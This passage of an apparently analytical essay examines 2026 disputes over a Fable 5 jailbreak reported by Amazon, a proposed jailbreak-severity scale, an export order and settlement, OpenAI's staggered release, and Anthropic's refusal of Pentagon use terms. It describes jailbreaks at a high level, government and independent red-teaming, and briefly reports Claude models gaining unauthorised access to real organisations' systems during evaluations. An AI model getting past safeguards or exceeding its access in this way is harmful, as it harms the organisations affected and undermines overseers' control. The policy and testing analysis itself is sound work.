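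Anthropic did know a jailbreak was possible, but this is a weak complaint because the company had said so at launch and no other lab can rule one out either. Officials still insisted on guardrails that users could not bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite.

The government has a better argument. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models national security threats because none exceeded the level Mythos had set. An attacker who completely defeats Fable's safeguards gets access to Mythos, while defeating GPT-5.5's safeguards only gives access to GPT-5.5. A small weakness in Fable's safeguards therefore deserves more attention than the same weakness in a less capable model, even if both models give identical answers on easy code. That is a good reason to test urgently, but it doesn't show that Amazon's method caused a complete failure.

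The order also had grounds that a replication test couldn't address. According to HEAL Security, the Commerce Department's letter cited a rule about technology reaching foreign military-intelligence users. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's release. By then Anthropic had widened access to Mythos, including to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) suggests that officials may also have feared theft of the model's weights, the file of numbers that holds its capabilities.

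In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that issued the order, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (S&P Global, 2026).

CAISI's own conclusion is unclear. After Anthropic's staff met its researchers in mid-June, the administration still believed that users could bypass some of Fable's guardrails and reach Mythos's abilities, according to people briefed on the talks and quoted in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

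If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, the technical case for the order looks weak. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and Kessler did not repeat it in the testimony S&P Global describes. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording, and the department's reliance on new commitments from Anthropic, imply that the risk had fallen, not that the original judgment was wrong.

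### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed four criteria in its post of 30 June, and in early July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

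Capability gain is how much more attackers can do with the jailbreak than with the tools they already have. Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and prompting skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, so an already public technique gets the full score.

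Assessors add up the four scores to get a level, which they may then raise but not lower. But if capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak 0 overall. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. At that time, a jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. It would rate 0 today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

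Each side's public statements suggest how it would score Amazon's finding.

| Criterion | Anthropic's likely view | The government's likely view |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | None: weaker models did the same work | High: the method could open abilities that only Mythos has |
| Breadth | Narrow: it helped only with finding and repairing flaws | Wide: it opened Mythos's full hacking abilities |
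| Ease of weaponization | Fairly low: the researchers needed several manual steps | High: a reworded request was enough to get past the refusal |
| Discoverability | High: the method was simple, and the press soon described it | High, for the same reasons |

On Anthropic's view, the scoring ends at the first row, so it doesn't matter that almost anyone could find the technique. The result therefore depends heavily on who picks the comparison models and the test code. The principle is sound, since attackers gain nothing from a jailbreak if they can get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic helped write the scale, and its own incident would probably score zero on it, which is a reason to let someone else do the scoring.

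The rest of the draft is less favourable to Anthropic. The company lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable should block, so the exploit demonstration looks like a lapse by its own standard, even if a harmless one. Assessors may also raise a jailbreak's level if nobody can fix it soon. Moussouris meant to defend Fable when she said the behaviour couldn't be fixed, but under this rule her argument would support a higher level.

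*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes slightly different criteria: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. The useful addition is depth, or whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task. A depth score would reflect the difference between Amazon's researchers, who had to assemble their result by hand, and AISI, which got Fable to take several malicious steps.

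Interest in a common scale continued after the dispute ended. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a rating system modelled on the one security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). The proposal doesn't bind the Commerce Department, which could still act on a jailbreak with a low score.

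### Reasons to distrust each side

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, it had filed to list its shares, and the order took away its best product. Its first public statement was also more favourable to Fable than the later evidence was. The company described a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but did not mention the exploit demonstration or that, by Moussouris's account, some of the flaws were newly planted. Haste could explain both omissions, but they favoured Anthropic.

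Anthropic had only a few hours between the first demand and the shutdown, which was enough to run Amazon's examples through GPT-5.5 but probably not to design a fair test on harder targets. It also couldn't check evidence it wasn't allowed to see. If officials had intelligence that a foreign service was trying to get hold of Mythos, Anthropic could have been wrong about the danger even if it was right about the jailbreak.

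Labs also miss problems in their own records. In July Anthropic went back through transcripts of its hacking tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It began that review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

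The government's judgment was no more trustworthy. It imposed the controls a day after Jassy's call and, according to Anthropic, had offered only verbal evidence. Kessler told the House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and the law did not require them to. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months, and a source familiar with its thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be an "attitude fix". Officials dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which does not answer her technical points.

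Some of the disagreement may not have been technical. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi argues that Amazon's method gave no meaningful help beyond what Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 could give. He also mentions the possibility, which he doubts, that the government did not want people to have a model this good at repairing code. In that case, even flawless tests by Anthropic could fail to change anyone's mind.

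Of the parties, Amazon has the most credible claim to sincerity. Its investment of at least $13 billion in Anthropic gave it an obvious reason to keep quiet, so its alarm was probably sincere. But that is little evidence of whether officials interpreted its report correctly.

### Outside checks

Moussouris provided a partial check. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Anthropic chose her, and she had spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order. Moussouris said her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's paper, so the letter is useful evidence about what other models can do but not about what the researchers found. The outside technical review of the paper therefore depended largely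 on her reading.

Government testers can do better if they get access early. In 2025 CAISI and AISI found a range of vulnerabilities in Anthropic's classifiers, some before release, when they were easier to fix. But labs give this access voluntarily. Anthropic later kept a newer Claude model out of AISI's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

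Independent researchers can also compare labs' models under identical conditions. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts. FAR.AI published this four weeks after Fable's return, so Fable's result probably reflects the improved classifier and can't show how good the June safeguards were.

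For the next dispute, CNAS recommends a standing process in which CAISI and the NSA reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variants, test it on models from across the industry and score it. Trying variants matters most because it could show whether a trick that works on easy code also works on hard code. The NSA could also weigh classified evidence that a lab can't see. A lab could prepare by giving an independent tester a sealed set of difficult flaws before launch. Within hours of a government complaint, the tester could then start checking whether the jailbreak works on hard code, using flaws chosen before either side had a result to defend.

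## Obeying an order while contesting it

Good tests take days, but an order can take effect within hours. A lab that can't prove its case in time may have to obey first and keep arguing. American steel companies did this in 1952 and won in court. Anthropic also obeyed under protest in June 2026, but it settled with the government instead of suing.

### How the steel companies won in eight weeks

On 8 April 1952, hours before a nationwide steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman said the war in Korea made a stoppage too dangerous. Sawyer told the company heads to keep running the mills as managers for the government. They obeyed under protest, and that night their lawyers went to a judge's home to ask for an emergency order.

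One judge refused to block the seizure on 9 April. On 29 April another judge, David Pine, granted a preliminary injunction, an order blocking the seizure while the case was decided. The appeals court suspended it the next day. The Supreme Court then took the case without waiting for the appeals court to finish. On 2 June it ruled by six votes to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that Truman had no power to seize the mills.

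The companies moved fast, but their case also suited a fast ruling. Truman's order was public, and his lawyers relied on the president's constitutional powers rather than on any statute. The judges could therefore decide whether he had the power without deciding whether the army needed the steel. The companies would probably have lost on that second question, because they would have been arguing with generals in wartime.

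Obeying also did the companies little harm that a court couldn't undo. The mills kept making steel. The main danger was that Sawyer would raise the workers' pay, which the companies could hardly reverse later. While the Supreme Court considered the case, it left the mills under government control but barred Sawyer from changing pay or conditions unless the companies and the union agreed.

Truman kept the mills until the Court ruled, so there was still a dispute to settle. If he had returned them in May, there would probably have been no ruling, and a later president could have tried the same thing.

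### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. The company says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios. A couple of weeks earlier, though, the administration had threatened export controls because a foreign telecoms company had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company cut off that customer and didn't need the threat to do so.

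Amazon's warning about a jailbreak reached the Treasury on 11 June. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 12 June, in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to a customer's lawsuit described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department fairly often sends private notices to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment, telling them they need a licence to supply particular customers in China. The June order was probably a notice of this kind, but it was far broader because it covered every foreign national.

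The order was about foreigners, but its short deadline was much of the reason Americans lost access to the models too. Anthropic says it cut everyone off because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address gives a user's rough location but not their citizenship, and the order covered a Canadian living in California. Anthropic also couldn't just keep serving American companies, because many of them employ foreigners. With a few weeks' notice, it could have asked business customers to certify who their users were. But it had 90 minutes and faced a possible fine for each violation, so switching off both models was the only safe way to obey.

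Anthropic objected in public the same evening. It disputed the importance of the jailbreak and argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to every lab. The company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress has set out in law and that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said this order did not meet that test.

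Anthropic accepted that the government should have this kind of power but objected to how officials had used it. That position was consistent with the company's campaigning for AI regulation, but it gave a judge little to rule on. Anthropic did not argue that the department had exceeded its legal powers, and it did not explicitly reserve the right to sue. The statement may also have made the talks harder, since Axios reports that the company's public dismissal of Amazon's findings further inflamed the dispute. Anthropic's tone soon changed. When a reporter asked for comment on 24 June, the company pointed to an earlier statement saying it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership".

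### Talks and a staged return

The Commerce Department arranged to meet three of Anthropic's senior technical staff, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, on Monday, 15 June. The government also scheduled meetings with the CIA and with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to work out how Anthropic would follow the executive order of 2 June. Within days of the shutdown, the two sides planned to discuss much more than one jailbreak, including a voluntary testing scheme for labs.

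Mythos 5 returned first, on 26 June, when the government approved it for a set of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Government agencies chose them and published neither their names nor the criteria, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a nonprofit filed in a later lawsuit over the government's AI rules. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the public model, but officials could vet the hundred or so organisations that received it, which they couldn't do with the general public.

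Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

### A customer sued

Anthropic appears never to have challenged the order in court. The account of the episode in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a September court filing, cites only one lawsuit, by an Anthropic customer.

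That customer was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes AI software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported the next day. It asked the court to cancel the order. It called the harm "existential" because AI was advancing so fast that the company could never regain the ground it was losing to competitors.

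Legion alleged that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its most promising argument was probably that no existing export classification covers access to an AI model hosted in the cloud. Like the steel companies, Legion could challenge the government's authority without disputing its view of the danger. But the Commerce Department had a statute to rely on, which Truman's lawyers did not, and courts rarely find that the department has exceeded its export powers.

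Legion also had to show that the government had caused its loss, since Anthropic, not the government, had switched off the model. Legion wrote that Anthropic took "no independent action" and had obeyed under threat of penalties. Anthropic's public statement that it was removing access only to comply with the order would have helped Legion prove this. A lab's protest can therefore help a customer's lawsuit even if the lab never sues.

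No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after the models returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Courts usually dismiss a challenge to an order that no longer exists. They make exceptions if officials could easily repeat what they did, or if the action is always over before a court can review it. Legion might have qualified for an exception, but it would have had to keep paying lawyers to fight over a model it could already use again.

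Anthropic had good reasons not to sue. It was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts and preparing to list its shares, and Bove thinks open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the listing. A lawsuit would probably also have been slower than the talks. Anthropic had its models back after 19 days, while the steel companies needed three weeks to win their first ruling, which lasted a day, and 55 days to win the case. But no court ruled on the order Anthropic received, so the department can still issue the same kind of order, and the next lab won't know whether it is legal.

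### What Anthropic gave

The technical part of the settlement was the new safety classifier, which stops Amazon's technique almost every time but also flags more harmless coding requests. When it blocks a request, Fable's user gets a notice and an answer from the less capable Opus 4.8. The settlement therefore leaves ordinary programmers with weaker answers to some harmless questions.

Anthropic's promises went well beyond that jailbreak. When a new model significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, the company will give selected agencies expanded early access. They will test the model and its safeguards alongside Anthropic's technical staff before a broad release. The company also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to show them its reports on attackers before publishing them. It will set up teams to work on priorities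 it shares with the government, and provide a "significant" share of its computing power for government testing and research.

Outsiders can't tell exactly how much the government gained from the order, because Anthropic did not specify how much computing power it would provide or how long the early access would last. It also said that its list of promises combined new proposals with existing work, since it had been testing models with the government for nearly two years.

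### A corrected mistake or a concession

One reading is that officials made a mistake and corrected it in 18 days. Roughly the same users regained access to both models, Anthropic had shown that weaker models could find the same flaws, and the main technical change was one additional filter. If this is right, obeying the order while contesting it worked well, because Anthropic avoided any penalty and got a faster result than it could have expected from a court.

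Anthropic had called the order a misunderstanding, but the government never admitted a mistake. Anthropic ended the dispute by promising new safeguards and closer cooperation.

The other reading is that the government used a binding order to get cooperation it could not otherwise require. Before that order, Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. Officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. The executive order asks labs to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of exclusive early access and to join a clearinghouse for software flaws. By 30 June Anthropic had promised to expand early access and join the clearinghouse. It was still free to refuse, but its two best models were offline until the government was satisfied.

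Anthropic may not have minded most of these terms. It had spent ten weeks helping officials develop the approach behind the executive order, and it has long supported testing before release. Officials could also argue that early testing was the obvious remedy for their worry that safeguards might fail.

The second reading still explains more of what happened, especially the early meetings about the executive order. It is compatible with good faith, since officials could have sincerely feared the jailbreak and also seen a chance to get the cooperation they wanted. Whatever their motives, the government gained concessions without defending its legal authority in court, which gives it a reason to use this method again.

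### OpenAI's response to a request

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. A source told Axios that the offices made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic 12 days earlier. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

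On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback on them. Approved organisations regained access to Mythos 5 the same day, so for a short time customers needed the government's agreement to use either lab's strongest model.

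OpenAI, like Anthropic, thought its model was less dangerous than officials feared. It judged that the most powerful version, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell short of the "Cyber Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its own safety policy. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

OpenAI put a mild objection on record. It wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", and that it was taking a "short-term step" because this seemed the best path to a wider release. Altman told employees much the same in a memo. The objection had little legal value, because OpenAI had been free to refuse.

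CAISI then tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI said the government had given it a green light, and it released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. But Axios' *Scoop* quotes a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The official was right about the law, since the executive order rules out mandatory licensing and OpenAI had received no binding order. But the statement is hard to reconcile with a release in which officials reviewed the customers by name, two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best models. It also makes the government's part in the delay almost impossible to challenge, because a court has no decision to review if officials never made one. A request can therefore hold back a model nearly as effectively as an order.

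OpenAI's choice still made commercial sense. It kept some customers throughout and waited 13 days for a general release. It had planned two more weeks of human testing before the wider launch, so the request may have delayed the launch very little. Fear of an order like Anthropic's was probably not its only motive, because Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before that order.

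Anthropic published a list of its commitments, but the public knows less about what OpenAI conceded. Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the wider pattern in Fortune as an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

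### Suing for the rules

Around 1 August, the administration finished its framework for reviewing models before release, but did not publish it. On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme under the Freedom of Information Act. The nonprofit sued on 1 September. It argued that courts cannot review government action they cannot identify, and that companies cannot know what a secret framework requires of them. Legion's chief executive supported the suit in the *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026).

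The suit has revealed little. According to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the government handed over 132 pages in mid-September, which revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement in September.

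The government did have to list the records it was withholding. One is the framework, which is seven pages long. Another 28 are messages telling labs which partners may use a model before its release, so officials were still approving customers by name as late as 17 September. The only record the government cited for the scheme's legal authority is a draft executive order from May, which includes a discussion with government lawyers.

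It withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, under an exemption that protects only properly classified material. That looks inconsistent, because a White House official had acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified, but said officials weren't going to "broadcast" it. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by early November.

Winning this case would not overturn any restriction on a model. But the documents could help a lab or a customer show what officials demanded and what power they thought they had. They would also help test the claim by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, that the framework is a licensing system and voluntary "in name only".

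### What a protest needs

A protest has practical effect only if the government has to respond to it, which requires a written objection, evidence, a deadline and a route to review. The steel companies had all four, but neither AI lab did.

| | Steel companies, 1952 | Anthropic, June 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written objection | The president lacked the power | The finding was minor and the process unfair | The arrangement should not become permanent |
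| Evidence | Little needed, because the dispute was about law | Tests on weaker models | Its own safety tests, then CAISI's |
| Deadline | Court dates | None announced | A hoped-for release in "the coming weeks" |
| Route to review | Federal courts | None used, though a customer sued | None |

The lab should make its objection to the agency as well as to the public. It should separate the legal grounds from the technical ones, explicitly reserve the right to sue, and propose a narrower way to comply. Anthropic, for example, could have offered to keep serving businesses that certified their users' citizenship. A lab can do all this in a private letter without embarrassing the officials it has to persuade.

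A lab should prepare its evidence before any order arrives, because obeying may make new tests much harder. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models. It also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating them at the time, according to The Next Web. Both lost access when their tests would have been most useful. A lab could arrange for a team of US citizens, inside or outside the company, to keep testing a model under an export ban.

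A lab that negotiates without a deadline can keep making concessions while its product stays offline. It could ask the agency for written reasons and an expiry date for the order, and say that it will sue on a set date if it gets neither. Legion sued 11 days after the order. A lab that had drafted its complaint in advance could sue much sooner, and still withdraw the suit if the talks succeeded.

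How a lab can get a demand reviewed depends on the kind of demand. Courts will rarely reconsider a technical judgment about exports, so a lab that disputes one needs the agency to accept an independent tester. If the government makes a request rather than issuing an order, the lab has to negotiate some form of review. The best time for OpenAI to do this was before it agreed to limit the launch, when it could have asked for written criteria, a named official and a decision date in return.

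## Refusing to loosen restrictions on use

In June the government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models. Over the previous autumn and winter, the Pentagon had wanted the company to loosen its limits on their use, and Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon had used Claude under those limits for more than a year before objecting to them.

### How the negotiation broke down

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partner companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the limits on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans already applied when the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

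In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to combat.

Anthropic dates the change to September 2025, when the two sides were discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked for its "all lawful uses" clause for the first time and wanted it to cover contractors too. Anthropic's terms already allowed some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining limits, but not the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

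From early December Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. The California court described their tone as consistently respectful. On 9 January Hegseth issued a memorandum that required "any lawful use" language, in a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, Michael could hardly give Anthropic an exception without departing from the Secretary's written policy.

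Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

When they met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon sent new contract language before the deadline, but that Anthropic said the new language made "virtually no progress" on the two limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

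At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation a little over an hour later and called his decision final.

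The department completed the paperwork afterwards. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei another draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received notice of its designation later that day. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

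Michael's email is hard to explain if he believed his memo, which called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. The California judge thought officials would probably have made a quiet deal once they had punished the company in public. A kinder explanation is that Michael still hoped to solve the problem by contract. But his memo also warned that Anthropic might secretly tamper with Claude, and no contract term would stop a company willing to do that.

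### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because it thought Claude would make mistakes. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that frontier AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He supported the partly autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses, and he accepted that fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but Amodei said the department had not accepted.

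Better models could remove this objection. Anthropic knows how Claude fails, and there is good reason to believe what it says about that, but the Pentagon also tests each model before using it and knows far more about weapons. The two sides could have agreed on a test that a model would have to pass before the ban ended. Without such a test, Anthropic alone would have decided when Claude was ready.

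The company's objection to surveillance was mainly about what the law allows. Amodei's example was that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations from companies without a warrant. A single record usually reveals little, and people would need a very long time to piece together millions of them, but AI can automatically combine them into a full picture of every American's life. An "all lawful uses" clause would not prevent this, because buying the data is legal.

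Anthropic also had a secondary, technical worry that Claude, when used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A perfectly reliable model would make the legal problem worse, because it would be better at assembling the records.

The obvious reply is that Congress should decide whether to change the law. But in late April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI.

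### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth's main argument was that a supplier must not hold a veto over lawful military operations. The best evidence for it is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December. He says Anthropic's leaders told him that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic says it never asked for a role in approving operations.

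Both sides may have been describing the same offer. Anthropic saw a procedure for exceptions as making its terms more flexible, but having to phone a company for permission in the middle of an operation looks a lot like a veto to a commander, even if the company always says yes. Anthropic would have done better to propose exceptions that both sides agreed on in advance.

The Pentagon also said it could not trust Anthropic. In his memo, Michael complained that the company had used the negotiations for publicity and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He added that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He later explained that an unnamed executive had made a comment to a software vendor that supports the department. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department before the designation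 that the company did not object to that use.

Government lawyers later dropped the claim that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a mission and argued instead that the company could secretly train its own "moral and policy judgments" into a future model. That is possible in principle, because nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, and tests may miss a rare behaviour. A company with strong moral objections to some uses also has more motive to do this than one without them.

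But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier, as a technology, than any other lab's model. Any risk that Anthropic might secretly alter a model would have been just as great if the company had accepted the Pentagon's clause, yet Hegseth had offered to drop the matter if it signed. Anthropic added in its brief that a real saboteur would have signed quietly and kept its access.

The judges who reviewed the designations disagreed. The California court found that officials had mainly wanted to punish a critic. The appeals court in Washington, which ruled on the parallel designation in September, found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

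### Threatening to compel and to exclude

On 24 February Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, and also to impose a supply-chain designation that would make the military remove it. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that the military badly needed Claude and the second implied that Claude was too dangerous for it to use. Amodei called them "inherently contradictory".

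Designating Anthropic a risk and forcing it to supply Claude could be consistent if the only worry was that Anthropic might withhold Claude at a bad moment. A government that needs a factory's product but distrusts its owner can take over the factory while looking for another. But the designation rested on the fear of sabotage. If officials believed Anthropic might corrupt its software, forcing it to deliver more would have increased the danger.

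Hegseth then excluded Anthropic and, in the same announcement, required it to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Some delay was sensible because removing software from working military systems is risky. Later events are harder to reconcile with the fear of sabotage. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the California court cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using it.

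The two threats make more sense as bargaining, since each gave Anthropic a reason to sign whether or not the threat described the company accurately.

### What the two limits could do

Suppose an officer had broken the terms and used Claude to choose targets for drones that no human supervised. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it would have learned of this only from a whistleblower, a journalist or the department itself. Its only remedies would have been to complain, go to court or decline to supply a newer model.

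A promise that Anthropic could not enforce was still useful. Large organisations employ lawyers to check what their contracts allow, and a written ban gives a cautious official grounds to object to a plan that would break it. Anyone who breaks the ban also has to hide this from colleagues.

The same features gave the Pentagon a reasonable complaint. Officers would have had to decide whether a mission counted as "lethal autonomous warfare", and some might have avoided uses that the terms allowed. Amodei told the department he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed an operation, but a military planning for future wars could still reasonably want clearer wording.

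If the two sides could not agree on wording, the department could have changed suppliers. In his public refusal, Amodei again offered to help with the move and said Claude would stay available, on the terms Anthropic had proposed, for as long as the department required. Hegseth would have had the supplier without these limits that he said he needed, and military operations would have continued without a gap.

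### What refusing cost Anthropic

The Pentagon cancelled its agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million over two years. That was a small loss for a company of Anthropic's size, but the reaction of other customers was potentially much more expensive.

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's announcement. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked it immediately. Over the next few days the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access, and the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal ordered Anthropic to stop work. A partner that had a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which involved neither weapons nor surveillance.

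More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. The company forecast that if the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

Anthropic made those forecasts while asking a court for protection, so it had a reason to stress the worst case. The forecasts were also never fully tested, because the California court suspended most of the measures after four weeks. The government made the fair point that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring, but the judge reasonably gave this little weight because her order was protecting the company by then. The designation clearly frightened customers, but this evidence doesn't show how much business Anthropic would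 have lost under a lasting ban.

Refusing also brought in some customers. Claude rose to number one in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, as users showed their support for Anthropic (The Decoder also describes a backlash against OpenAI). Phone subscriptions probably could not replace large corporate contracts, but they would have offset part of the loss.

Trade associations told the California court that contractors had frozen partnerships and were trying to work out whether products built with Claude's help broke the rules. The associations feared that the government could treat any of their members as it had treated Anthropic, without a finding or a hearing. A smaller lab with fewer commercial customers might not survive such treatment long enough to win in court.

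### The terms OpenAI accepted

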